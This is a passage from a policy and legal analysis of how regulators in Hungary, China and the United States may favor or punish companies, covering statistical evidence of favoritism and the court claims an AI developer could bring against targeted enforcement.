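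Klubrádió won 1,997 days after the council's refusal, but the judgment did not restore its frequency. In October 2026, the council's current president, Gábor Polyák, apologized to the station. Molnár (2026), in *Polyák Gábor bocsánatot kért a Klubrádiótól*, reports that he promised a new tender open to Klubrádió and its competitors. The head of the station's board replied that Klubrádió should get a frequency, because Hungary would be ignoring the judgment if a competitor won. Polyák says the law does not let the council award a frequency as compensation. The tender is expected in early 2027, and the winner could be on the air by the middle of that year, according to Ancsy (2026), in *Három fővárosi rádiós frekvenciát pályáztathat a közeljövőben a médiatanács*. By then Klubrádió will have been off the air for more than six years, partly because even a sympathetic regulator needs time to run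 a tender that is fair to other applicants.

### China's technology campaign: years of leniency, then a rush to punish

In China's campaign against its technology companies, enforcement varied more over time than between firms. On October 24, 2020, Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, criticized financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later, the authorities stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, which was about to raise more than $34 billion. They had a real concern about Ant, which arranged huge numbers of consumer loans but kept only about 2 percent of the lending on its own books, so banks would bear most of the losses if borrowers stopped paying.

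The campaign soon reached much of the industry. In April 2021, the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for making merchants sell only on its platform. Cybersecurity officials began investigating the ride-hailing company Didi two days after it listed its shares in New York, and ordered app stores to remove its app. Didi paid a fine of about $1.2 billion in July 2022. Large Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value during these years.

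The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang explains the pattern in her book *High Wire* (2024). In the lax phase, China's leaders want growth and have little time for the details of technology policy. Agencies depend on the leaders' approval, so they hesitate to punish successful companies, which also lobby them, and violations build up. Then a scandal or a signal from the top gets the leaders' attention, and the agencies compete to show that they are acting. They overshoot because few people inside the system dare to tell them to slow down. The leaders learn how much damage has been done only when share prices and investment fall, and then they signal the agencies to ease off. In March 2022, a senior economic official promised markets more predictable regulation. By February 2025, Ma had attended a meeting of business leaders with President Xi Jinping.

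Alibaba's case fits this account. China had an antimonopoly law from 2008, and Alibaba's rival JD.com complained about the exclusive deals in 2015. Regulators left the conduct unpunished for years, then imposed a record fine. Alibaba publicly accepted the fine and did not challenge it in court. The government described the campaign as a response to monopoly and the "disorderly expansion of capital". That explanation is somewhat plausible, since American and European regulators were pursuing large platforms for similar reasons at the time.

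Comparing Alibaba with Meituan, a food delivery company, comes close to testing whether the regulator would have treated another firm the same way. In October 2021, it fined Meituan 3.4 billion yuan for the same kind of exclusive dealing. The law allowed fines of 1 to 10 percent of a year's sales. Alibaba's fine was 4 percent of its domestic sales and Meituan's was 3 percent, though Meituan also had to refund deposits to merchants. That gap is too small to be good evidence that Ma's speech increased Alibaba's fine. If the speech mattered, it probably had more effect on when the campaign began and what happened to Ant than on the size of that fine.

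A period of lax enforcement can be dangerous for the companies that benefit from it. If a regulator ignores late incident reports from every AI developer for three years, each developer builds up a record of violations that a later official can use against it. A time limit on penalties for old violations would reduce that risk, but it would also reward a developer that hid a serious incident for long enough.

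### China's AI registration: how a filing became an approval

China has the closest existing thing to a licensing system for AI models, though its generative AI rules, which took effect on August 15, 2023, do not call it a license. The rules apply to services offered to the public in China and exempt research and internal use. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under earlier rules on algorithms, a company files within ten working days after launching a service.

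In practice, officials turned the filing for generative AI into a pre-launch step. A developer submits its documents and test results to the regulator's provincial office. Officials there can test the model and ask for changes before sending the application to the national office. If the service passes, it goes on a public list, and companies treat that listing as permission to open to everyone.

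The regulator calls the procedure a filing rather than a license, which matters legally. Under China's general law on administrative licenses, an agency cannot create a license through its own rules. It also normally has 20 working days to decide on an application, must give written reasons for a refusal, and must tell the applicant how to challenge it. Calling the step a filing lets the regulator avoid the objection that it created a license through its own rules, and leaves applicants with a weak claim to the law's protections. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that a company in Hangzhou failed its first attempt without learning exactly why. Its staff asked other companies what to change, and the whole process took months.

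Technical guidance published in February 2024 sets targets for the tests. Developers should prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of sampled answers should be acceptable. The model should refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set of harmless ones. These targets are more exact than anything in the American bills. But the first risk listed in the guidance is content that violates "core socialist values", and officials can ask questions the developer has never seen. An exact pass mark gives a company little protection if the grader can decide what counts as acceptable.

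Many services have passed, with 302 on the regulator's list by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025. Many other products needed only a simpler local registration because they were built on models that had already passed. Chinese developers have still released many competitive models under this system, so licensing need not stop an industry. But the list leaves out refusals and pending applications, so outsiders cannot calculate how many applicants fail or whether some wait longer than others.

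Strong evidence shows that the system controls what models can say about politics, but there is very little evidence that it favors one Chinese developer over another. The first group of developers to open their models to the public, in August 2023, included Baidu, several startups and state-backed laboratories. Alibaba, which had been a main target of the earlier campaign, followed about two weeks later. Officials' workload or the date of Alibaba's application could easily explain such a short delay. To detect favoritism, a researcher would need each company's application date, its test results and the changes that officials requested.

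The best sign that Chinese officials have pressured a company for reasons unrelated to AI safety involves a foreign firm. In June 2025, the *Financial Times*, citing unnamed people, reported that the trade dispute with the United States had led the regulator to hold up an application by Apple and Alibaba to offer Apple's AI features in China. If those people were right, officials used an AI safety procedure as leverage in the dispute without having to reject the application.

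### When rulers let courts bind them

Companies in these countries do sometimes get a fair hearing. In *Tying the Autocrat's Hands* (2015), which compares regions of China, the political scientist Yuhua Wang argues that an authoritarian ruler accepts fair courts in commercial cases when the ruler needs investors who have valuable assets, can take them elsewhere and lack political connections. Connected companies have less need of fair judges because they can call an official for protection. Wang finds that courts were fairer in regions with many foreign investors than in regions where most of the money came from Chinese ones. It is hard to tell which caused which, since foreign investors may also choose places where the courts are already better. Even where courts improved, they did not become fairer in political cases.

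Yukos fits the theory, since an oil field cannot move abroad. Ginsburg and Moustafa similarly expect rulers of resource-rich states to feel less need for independent courts. AI companies are harder to place, because their researchers and money can leave a country fairly easily, which should make a government more careful, but their data centers cannot. A well-connected developer may also prefer private access over general rules, as Heath suggested of American companies.

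### What carries over to countries with independent courts

Some of what happened in these countries depended on weak courts or a dominant ruling party, but some of it could happen in Washington. The cases are therefore too mixed for a common division that *Comparative authoritarian law* describes, in which courts and scholars tend to treat foreign legal systems either as similar enough to learn from or only as warnings.

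Independent courts make the greatest difference to how quickly targeted firms get relief. The American law firms got their first relief within a week of the orders against them, and Anthropic won its first ruling after 23 days. Klubrádió took five and a half years to win, and had to go to a court outside Hungary. An American president also cannot rewrite the constitution with one party's votes, as Orbán could.

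But an independent judge reading the Hungarian statute honestly might also have ruled against Klubrádió, because the station had broken the rule and the statute required the refusal. The D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's designation under a broad law, and no one suggested that the government controlled the court. The EU court could test the statute itself against a higher standard, proportionality. American judges have no general standard of that kind for economic regulation. If Congress wants them to reject a ban over a trivial fault, it has to write that limit into the law, as the AI Kill Switch Act does for its orders.

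The other tactics depend less on bad courts, because officials can use them without disobeying a judge. A sudden audit could reduce an American company's share price in a day. A regulator anywhere can ignore a rule for years and then enforce it, or turn a filing requirement into an approval requirement by letting companies know they should wait.

Like the American cases, these cases came to light because something seemed to have gone wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often such abuse happens. Turkish inspectors audited many companies whose owners had not offended anyone, and some of those companies surely owed the tax. Other stations may have lost their licenses under Hungary's automatic rule for reasons unrelated to politics. To measure the effect of a company's standing with the government, a researcher would need data on the companies that officials left alone as well as the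 ones they punished.

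## Statistical studies of favoritism in enforcement

Statistical studies can test whether political ties changed how officials treated companies, after accounting for legitimate reasons to treat them differently. In the earlier notation, a researcher tries to hold *v* constant and checks whether *p* still changes with *s*.

### Exemptions from the China tariffs

In July 2018, the first Trump administration began imposing tariffs on Chinese goods and let importers apply for exemptions. The Office of the U.S. Trade Representative, part of the executive branch, decided every application alone. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2024) studied 7,015 applications from publicly traded companies, of which the office approved 14.6 percent.

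They compared these decisions with donations by each company's political action committee in the 2016 election. An increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how much donations varied among companies, raised the chance of approval by 3.94 percentage points for Republican donations and lowered it by 3.40 points for Democratic ones. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Donations improved odds of avoiding Trump tariffs, study finds* (2024), about $35,000 in donations to Republicans improved a company's odds from roughly one in seven to one in five.

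Donors may differ from other companies in ways that would affect an honest official's decision. Fotak and colleagues therefore controlled for each company's size, profits and industry, and for the government's stated criteria, such as whether the importer could buy a substitute outside China. Companies had probably not donated to win exemptions, because the donations came about two years before the tariffs and share prices fell when the government announced them. The result also held among companies that applied for the same product code and received different answers. This comparison is close to swapping two companies' names, although one code can cover different goods.

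Politics mattered less than the official criteria. Products in China's industrial strategy were 67.3 points less likely to win an exemption. The study estimates that political spending added a net 94 approvals to the 930 or so that the office would otherwise have granted. The net figure understates the distortion, because some companies lost exemptions while others gained them.

The study's main weakness is that companies choose whether to donate, so an unmeasured difference between donors could explain part of the gap. The study also covers only one administration. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers wrote that they were then obtaining data on the relatively few exemptions handled under President Biden.

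The same administration ran a separate exemption program for steel and aluminum tariffs, in which donations made no detectable difference across 14,671 requests. An inspector general oversaw that program, and the public could comment on applications. Fotak and colleagues think this oversight explains the result. They may be right, but the Commerce Department also approved almost 89 percent of those requests, so a company had less need of political help.

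### Why the pool has to be large

Suppose an agency approves 18 percent of 1,000 applications from one party's donors and 12 percent of 1,000 similar applications from the other party's donors. Chance would typically shift the gap between the groups by about 1.6 points, so a 6-point gap is very unlikely to be luck. With only 10 applications in each group, the typical shift would be about 16 points, and a researcher could learn almost nothing from a 6-point gap.

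Researchers need a larger pool of applications to detect a smaller bias. They need about 1,400 applications in each group, for example, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between approval rates of 14.6 and 18.5 percent, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm. A large pool also makes it easier to find pairs of companies with similar products, profits and records but different political ties.

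### Merger reviews and pollution fines

American companies must notify the government of any merger above a certain size, and either the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission reviews it. Researchers can therefore study every large merger, including those officials might have preferred to ignore. *Political Influence and Merger Antitrust Reviews* (Mehta, Srinivasan and Zhao, 2017) covers 1,013 mergers from 1998 to 2010. It measures how long the members of Congress representing each company's headquarters had served on the two judiciary committees, which oversee both agencies.

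Among the mergers most likely to reduce competition, one standard deviation more seniority among the buyer's legislators was associated with a 12.1 percent higher chance of early clearance and a review 5.8 days shorter, compared with an average of 139 days for all the mergers. When the company being bought had powerful representatives, friendly mergers went more smoothly and hostile ones met more obstacles, which is consistent with legislators helping local companies get what they wanted. Seats on other powerful committees had no such effect. The published version, *The Politics of M&A Antitrust* (2020), also concludes that politically connected companies receive favorable reviews.

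The data leave out mergers that companies abandoned during review, some perhaps because officials had privately discouraged them. The government tried to block only six of the mergers studied, so the evidence mostly concerns how quickly and easily companies won approval. The pressure came from legislators, so the study does not measure what a hostile president could do.

*Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement* (Heitz, Wang and Wang, 2021) compared companies whose favored congressional candidates had narrowly won with companies whose candidates had narrowly lost, in elections decided by less than five percentage points. Luck partly decides such close elections, so the two groups of donors should otherwise be similar.

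The study covers Clean Air Act enforcement, using 4,805 yearly company records and elections from 1980 to 2010. Companies that had backed more winning candidates polluted no less than others, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) investigated them just as often, but they received fewer penalties. A study of investigations alone would therefore have missed the favoritism. An increase of one standard deviation in a company's share of winners was associated with total fines about 4.4 percent lower. That percentage is uncertain because more than three quarters of the records contain no fine, and the estimate can depend on how a study treats those zeros.

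### Conflicting results in securities enforcement

More of these studies examine the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices companies' financial reports, and their findings conflict. Correia (2014), in *Political connections and SEC enforcement*, found that companies with long-term political connections were less likely to face enforcement and paid lower penalties when they did. International Business Times reports that Correia examined companies that had corrected their published accounts between 1996 and 2006, since such corrections often lead to an investigation. Companies that gave $1 million more over five years were half as likely to be prosecuted. Comparing only companies that had corrected their accounts is better than including those with clean accounts, but a correction can follow either an honest mistake or a fraud, and connected companies may have made more honest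 mistakes.

Individual executives may benefit too. *Negation of Sanctions* reports that, among executives accused of fraud, each additional $10,000 a year in political contributions was associated with 53 fewer days barred from running a public company.

Heese, Khan and Ramanna (2017), in *Is the SEC captured?*, studied an earlier stage, when SEC staff review a company's annual report and send a letter if they have questions. Companies that made political contributions had a 38.5 percent chance of receiving a letter, compared with 33.7 percent for similar companies that did not. Their reviews also covered more topics and more often involved senior staff. Heese and colleagues suggest that the staff treat political connections as a warning sign and fix problems early, which would leave fewer cases for enforcement. That could explain part of Correia's result without favoritism. Alternatively,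 the staff may review connected companies carefully, and the politically appointed commissioners, who vote on enforcement, may go easier on them later. Heese and colleagues doubt this because it does not explain the extra letters.

Khokhar and Shahriari (2022), in *Is the SEC captured?*, contradict Correia more directly. They found that better-connected companies and executives were more likely to face criminal charges or bans and received higher fines.

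The studies may disagree partly because they measure political activity at different times. In Steel's *Lobbying Against Enforcement*, companies increased their lobbying spending by about 32 percent after the SEC began investigating them. If a researcher measures lobbying after an investigation begins, companies in trouble will look well connected, and any help they get from lobbying will be hard to detect. Fotak and colleagues avoided this problem by using donations made before the tariffs existed.

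### Newer evidence from 2025 and 2026

On March 10, 2025, the SEC moved the power to open formal investigations from its nonpartisan enforcement director to its commissioners, two Republicans and one Democrat. *The Market Value of Political Alignment* (Hafeez, Tosun and Eshraghi, 2026) examined the share prices of 766 companies over the next three days. Companies whose chief executives leaned Republican gained about 0.7 percent after adjusting for the market, or $139 million for a company of average size. Companies with Democratic-leaning chief executives had no statistically significant loss.

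This study measures what investors expected, not what the SEC did. Investors may simply have expected weaker enforcement for everyone and thought it would help Republican-leaning companies most. The study's check supports this reading. When the SEC moved the same power from the commissioners to its staff in 2009, under a Democratic president, Republican-leaning companies lost value. If investors had mainly feared favoritism by the president's party, those companies should have gained. Hafeez and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Pandey and colleagues, which found more investigations of companies whose politics differed from the administration's, even after controlling for the risk of misconduct.

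Lists of canceled cases are harder to interpret. Bloomberg Law's *White-Collar Enforcement Sinks Under Trump, Group Says* (2026) reports that the progressive advocacy group Public Citizen counted at least 162 corporate enforcement actions that the Trump administration canceled in its first year back in office and 14 more that it halted. Public Citizen's *Canceled Corporate Enforcement* (2026) found that 55 of the companies that benefited, or one third, had ties to the administration. To know whether that is high, we would need the share with ties among companies whose cases continued. If it was also one third, the list would show no sign that ties helped. Large companies often have political ties, and Steel found that about half of SEC investigations involve companies that lobby.

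Competitors can also make enforcement uneven. Weschle (2026) studied more than 8,000 facilities over 12 years of EPA enforcement and found evidence that companies report their rivals' violations, especially violations likely to cause serious harm. An honest regulator that follows up on such tips will act more often against companies with watchful rivals. The June 2026 action against Anthropic, for example, began with a tip from a competitor, Amazon.

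### Why the method fails with five developers

Frontier AI has too few companies for these methods to work. Suppose a law covers five developers, and officials take three actions, all against company A. If each action were equally likely to fall on any of the five, the chance that all three would hit the same company is 5 × (1/5)^3, or 4 percent, so the pattern looks suspicious. But if A makes half of the risky releases and officials act without bias, the chance that all three fall on A is (1/2)^3, or 12.5 percent.

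| Number of actions | Chance that all hit the same company if all five are equally likely targets | Chance that all hit A if it makes half of the risky releases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 25% |
| 3 | 4% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 0.16% | 3.1% |

The probability that the officials are honest also depends on what else we know, so neither number gives it alone. Suppose that, before the first action, an observer sees a 10 percent chance that officials are targeting A and would direct all three actions at it. If honest officials would choose among the five developers equally, the chance of three actions against A in particular is only 0.8 percent, and the observer's estimate should rise from 10 percent to about 93 percent. If A makes half of the risky releases, the estimate should rise only to about 47 percent. The conclusion depends heavily on A's share of the risk, which is probably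 what A and the government disagree about.

The calculation also assumes that the actions are independent, but an honest official who found one serious fault at A would watch it more closely and might find two more. The number of actions in the 2026 disputes is also unclear. The Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic and the Commerce Department's letter could count as three actions, or as two because both designations came from the same contract dispute.

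More detailed data about the developers would not solve this. If a researcher records the revenue, computing power, number of foreign customers and past incidents of five developers, a standard statistical model can usually use those four variables to fit any pattern of enforcement perfectly, including a deliberately biased one. More cases would help, but an AI regulator that made ten licensing decisions a year would need about 280 years to decide the 2,800 applications required to detect a bias as small as the one in the tariff example.

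### What an AI law would have to record

An AI regulator will issue few orders, but it may send hundreds of requests and make many small decisions about each company. A law could require it to record the date and content of every request for information, the company's answer, how long each application took, every refusal and every condition attached to an approval. An auditor could then see whether company A's treatment changed after it criticized the president. If the usual wait for A's applications rose from 12 days to 40 after A sued, while company B's stayed at 12, the regulator would have to explain the difference. A thousand requests to A would be less informative than requests to a thousand companies, but the auditor could read the files and check whether A's newer models needed more testing.

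Records of decisions not to act are the most important and the easiest to leave out. If officials open a file only when they decide to investigate, a company they protect will never appear in the data. The law would have to require officials to open a file whenever a company reports an incident, a model fails a test, an auditor refers a danger or a member of the public sends a credible tip. An official could close the file without acting but would have to give a signed and dated reason. Suppose companies A and B report the same fault, and officials order A to withdraw its model but close B's file with the note "fixed within two days". An auditor could check whether A had fixed its fault just as quickly.

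The auditor also needs to know how dangerous the models were that regulators did not act against. An AI law could provide this information by requiring the same tests for every covered model, much as every large merger goes through review.

These records don't have to delay an urgent order, since an official can write the entry the same day. They would take staff time, and a dishonest official could write a bland reason or threaten a company by phone. Requiring officials to log calls with companies would help only if they obeyed or the companies kept their own notes.

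Someone outside the agency must also be able to read the records. The tariff researchers could download the applications and decisions from government websites, and Steel obtained some of the SEC's investigation data through a freedom-of-information request. Because the state AI laws exempt incident reports from such requests, an independent auditor would have to read the records, like the inspector suggested earlier for those reports. The auditor could publish the number of requests, the waiting times and the closed cases for each developer.

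## Courts: what a targeted firm must prove and how fast it can win

An AI company that thinks officials have singled it out must fit its own case to a claim that American courts recognize, but it does not need thousands of cases to win. The main claims are unequal treatment, retaliation for speech, arbitrary decision-making and unfair procedure. Each requires different proof, so companies usually bring several at once.

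### Unequal treatment

In the 1880s, San Francisco required the city supervisors' permission to run a laundry in a wooden building. The supervisors refused about 200 Chinese applicants and approved all but one of about 80 others. In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), the Supreme Court held that the supervisors had denied the Chinese applicants equal protection by applying a neutral law "with an evil eye and an unequal hand". There was no innocent explanation for such a large disparity across about 280 applicants, and an AI regulator that supervises five companies will never produce comparable evidence.

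Later cases made the claim harder to prove. David Wayte refused to register for the military draft and told the government so in letters. Officials at first prosecuted only men who had reported themselves or whom others had reported, and Wayte argued that this punished outspoken opponents. In *Wayte v. United States* (1985), the Court required proof that a policy had a discriminatory effect and that officials chose it at least partly for that effect. Wayte lost because the government had lawful reasons for prosecuting men who wrote in. They were easy to find and had admitted breaking the law on purpose. An AI regulator that investigated only companies that reported their own incidents could use similar reasons to defeat a claim by the most candid company.

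*United States v. Armstrong* (1996) limits defendants' access to evidence of selective prosecution. Defendants charged with crack cocaine offenses in Los Angeles wanted prosecutors' files to show that race had influenced the charges. They had found that the defendant was black in all 24 such cases the federal public defender closed in 1991. The Supreme Court refused their request because a defendant must first produce some evidence that prosecutors could have charged similar people of another race and did not.

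Company A would therefore have to find a rival with a similar model and a similar flaw that officials knew about but did not act on. A has only four rivals, so there may be no such company. If B's model has the same flaw, the government can answer that B has fewer users or better filters, and it may be right. The best evidence may be in B's confidential incident report, which A cannot get without first showing roughly what it contains. In June 2026, Anthropic could at least point to GPT-5.5 as a comparison, because anyone could test that model.

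*Armstrong* was a criminal case, and a company suing over an agency's order normally receives the agency's record of that decision. But the record of an order against firm A need not include the agency's reasons for taking no action against firm B.

A single victim can also bring an equal-protection claim. An Illinois village demanded a 33-foot strip of Grace Olech's land before it would connect her house to the water supply, although it had asked her neighbors for only 15 feet. She said the village was angry about an earlier lawsuit. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the Court let her case proceed because she alleged that officials had intentionally treated her differently from similar people without a rational reason. Firm A could make the same argument if the regulator tested its model for 90 days and a similar model from Firm B for three days.

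However, judges accept almost any plausible reason as rational. In *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008), the Court refused to let public employees bring such claims and noted that some decisions, such as which of many speeding drivers to stop, depend on individual judgment. Officials would say the same about choosing which AI company to inspect first. In *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal analysis that favors licensing dangerous models, Mark and Scher also consider equal protection unlikely to matter in lawsuits over restrictions on releasing such models.

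### Retaliation for speech

Retaliation is often A's best claim because A can prove it without finding a comparable company. The test comes from *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977). An Ohio school district did not rehire a teacher who had told a radio station about a staff dress code and had made obscene gestures at students. The Court held that the teacher had to show that protected speech was a substantial or motivating factor in the decision. The district could still win by showing that it would have made the same decision without the speech. AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* applies these elements to Anthropic and adds that the company must have suffered a material harm.

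The district's defense would also protect an honest AI regulator. If A criticized the president and then released a model that failed a published weapons test, an official who withdrew every model that failed the test could withdraw A's, even if he was glad to do it.

A targeted firm will rarely have proof of motive as plain as in the law-firm cases. In ruling for Jenner & Block, the court wrote that the president's order "makes no bones about why it chose its target" (reproduced by FindLaw). An official who has read that ruling can leave his reasons out of the next order.

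The Anthropic rulings raise the harder problem of deciding which of a company's acts the government punished. Judge Lin attributed the government's action to the company's public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit attributed it to the company's refusal of a contract term. EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), from a digital rights group that filed briefs for the company, notes that Lin left open whether a company's choices about how people may use its technology are protected speech. If they are not, an official can say that he punished the company for its refusal, not for its public statements. Companies often refuse a term and publicly explain why in the same week, which makes the two motives hard to separate.

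Lin also considered the *Pickering* test, under which courts weigh the speech of government employees and contractors against the government's interest in running its operations. In her order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, she held that the test did not apply and that Anthropic would have won under it anyway.

A company that has broken a rule may face another obstacle. In *Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019), the Court held that a person whom police had good legal grounds to arrest usually cannot claim retaliation. It made an exception when objective evidence shows that police usually don't arrest people for the same conduct, such as jaywalking. In *Gonzalez v. Trevino* (2024), it relaxed the exception, holding that a Texas councilwoman did not need to find an identical case. She had searched a decade of county records and found nobody charged for conduct like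 hers.

Judges might not apply *Nieves* to an agency that spends weeks on a decision, because the Court was worried about police officers who have to act in seconds. If they do apply it, a vague AI law will help a hostile official even more. Every developer will have committed some violation, and to show that the agency usually ignores that violation, A would need a long enforcement record, which a new regulator doesn't have.

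Officials might also punish a firm through other companies. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator had offered to overlook insurers' unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce a third party into punishing someone's speech. A regulator who pressed a cloud company to drop A for its views would be doing the same thing. But A would have to show that the pressure led the company to drop it. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), people whose posts social media companies had removed could not sue federal officials because they had not shown that the officials' pressure, rather than the companies' own policies, probably caused the removals.

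### Arbitrary decisions and false reasons

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law governing federal agencies, lets a judge set aside an arbitrary decision. Mark and Scher explain the test from a 1983 case about car safety, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*. An agency fails the test if it considers factors that Congress did not intend, ignores an important part of the problem, contradicts its own evidence or gives an implausible explanation. They conclude that an AI regulator would have to apply its criteria consistently. If A's and B's models failed the regulator's own tests equally, A could win without proving why officials spared B.

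A court can also reject a reason because it is false. In 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross decided to add a citizenship question to the census and said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting rights. The files showed that Ross had wanted the question from the start and had looked for an agency to request it. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), five of the nine justices found the explanation "contrived" and sent the decision back.

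The Court allows officials to have political reasons as well as the ones they state, and a challenger usually gets documents beyond the official record only after a strong showing of bad faith. The agency can also try again with a better explanation. The census challengers won in practice because the government ran out of time to do that before it had to print the forms. But a company whose model is offline loses money every week the agency spends on a new explanation.

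The APA does not cover the president's own acts, as the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992). Firm A would have to sue the agencies that carried out a presidential order or argue that the order violated the Constitution.

### Unfair procedure

Due process usually requires the government to give a company notice and a chance to respond before taking away something the law protects. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), judges weigh the company's interest, the risk of a mistake without more procedure, and the burden on the government. Lin held that the Pentagon should have heard Anthropic before acting because it had not shown that the matter was urgent. The 2018 procurement act lets an agency postpone notice for an "urgent national security interest". According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion, prompt notice afterward and a fair chance to object were enough (Civil Rights Litigation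 Clearinghouse case file).

A company may still have no right to a hearing if it doesn't yet have anything that officials can take away. A license clearly qualifies, but an application that has sat unanswered for 90 days may not. Mark and Scher think due process poses little difficulty for AI licensing, but advise legislators to define what a developer is entitled to and when.

A firm keeps part of this right even when the government relies on secret evidence. In 2012, President Obama ordered a Chinese-owned company, Ralls, to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. Almost two years later, the D.C. Circuit held that Ralls should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to rebut it. The ruling gave Ralls better procedure but did not return its wind farms. An official who loses a due-process case can still reach the same decision after holding the hearing.

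A company might also challenge a demand for information. The Institute for Justice (2026), a libertarian law firm, argued in a brief supporting the targeted law firms that forcing contractors to disclose ties to those firms is unconstitutional because it invites official retaliation. It relied on *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's rule requiring charities to disclose their major donors to the state. The argument would apply much better to a demand for A's customer list than to a duty to report a dangerous malfunction.

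### Why favors are harder to challenge than attacks

In the early 1980s, prisoners facing lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using drugs it had not approved for executions. The agency refused. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges normally cannot review such a refusal, because an agency has to choose how to use its staff and money. Congress can change this by telling an agency when it must act. The Court did not decide whether judges could review an agency's general policy of abandoning its duties.

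An AI law that says the secretary "may" order a dangerous model off the market would almost certainly leave the choice to the secretary. If it says the secretary "shall" act whenever a model fails a specified test, someone could ask a judge to enforce that duty, but they must have standing, a personal stake that the court can protect. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court held that two states lacked standing to make federal officials arrest more immigrants.

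A favor is easier to challenge when it takes the form of an approval. In 1998, banks won a Supreme Court case against a federal agency that had let a rival credit union accept more kinds of customers. Company A could similarly argue that an agency had licensed B's model unlawfully. A licensing system would therefore give A a document to challenge, which it lacks today, but suing would risk angering the regulator that decides A's own applications.

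### National security and the limits of relief

Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to agencies about what a statute means, but they still defer to them about danger. CCIA quotes the D.C. Circuit on the need for "more deference" when a case involves assessments of national security. An official who has a choice of reasons will therefore often do best to cite national security.

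The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 goes further and exempts decisions made under it from the APA's rules on judicial review. If Anthropic had sued over the June letter, it could not have relied on *State Farm* or, probably, on the census case. It could have claimed retaliation or a denial of due process, since courts rarely read a statute as blocking constitutional claims. It could also have argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers, which Rozenshtein's doubts about foreign use of software would support. But that kind of claim, which the Supreme Court called "essentially a Hail Mary pass" in 2025, succeeds only against a plain violation.

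The government has claimed that no court may review a revoked security clearance. Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al* reports that the government's lawyer said this would hold even if a president revoked a clearance because someone refused to pay a $1 million bribe.

One firm's win may not protect other firms. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a court order blocking a government policy should generally be no broader than needed to protect the people who sued. A court ruling for A could still stop officials from punishing A's customers for using its model, because A would otherwise gain little from winning. But if an unlawful licensing rule also covered B and C, they might have to sue separately.

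The decision left two ways around this, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026). A class action can protect a whole group, but the group must be too large for its members to sue together, so five developers would not qualify, though their customers might. The APA may also let a judge cancel an agency's rule for everyone. The Congressional Research Service's *“Set Aside” and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* notes that the Supreme Court has not settled whether it does. JD Supra's *Universal Vacatur in Transition* describes a ruling that *CASA* does not prevent it. Neither route helps much with export controls, where the APA's review provisions do not apply.

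The government can also end a case by withdrawing the challenged act. Law360's *DC Circ. Voids Block On OMB Funding Freeze* reports that the D.C. Circuit threw out an injunction because the White House budget office had rescinded the memo at issue. An official could do the same to A by lifting an order shortly before a ruling, after the damage was done. The Supreme Court made that harder in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), which requires the government to show that it will not repeat the conduct. A would rarely get its money back even if its case survived, because the APA does not provide damages and the Court refused in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) to let people sue individual federal officials for damages over retaliation.

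### How relief compares with the life of a model

Suppose, as before, that a rival takes 120 days to catch up with a new model. The table applies the waiting times from the recent disputes to that model.

| Dispute | Days from the government's action to the first effective relief | Share of the model's lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| Four law firms | 1 to 6 | 1% to 5% |
| Anthropic in California | About 30 | 25% |
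| ABC | 211 | All of it |
| Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit | None when the court ruled after 206 | All of it |

The 120 days are invented, and real leads can be shorter. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public 27 days after the June letter to Anthropic.

A judge can act quickly by pausing a government order before deciding whether it is lawful. The judge considers whether the company will probably win, whether it will suffer harm that money cannot repair, and how a pause would affect others and the public. The D.C. Circuit weighed these factors and refused to pause the Department of War's designation of Anthropic as a "supply-chain risk." The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the court's order, which ran to four pages according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply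 chain risk’ designation*.

According to the docket kept by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court took 28 days to rule on the request for a pause. Written arguments and preparation for the hearing took another 41 days. After the hearing, 129 days passed before the decision, almost two thirds of the 200 days since Anthropic filed. This case was expedited, so a law that only requires courts to "expedite" review may achieve little. Congress would have to set a deadline for the ruling.

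If the full court agrees to rehear Anthropic's case, as Morse expects, a decision would probably take even longer. In a dispute over $20 billion in clean-energy grants, a panel ruled for the government in September 2025, and the full court did not reverse that ruling until 2026, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Leaves EPA Grant Injunction Intact*.

### Automatic stays, burdens and closed hearings

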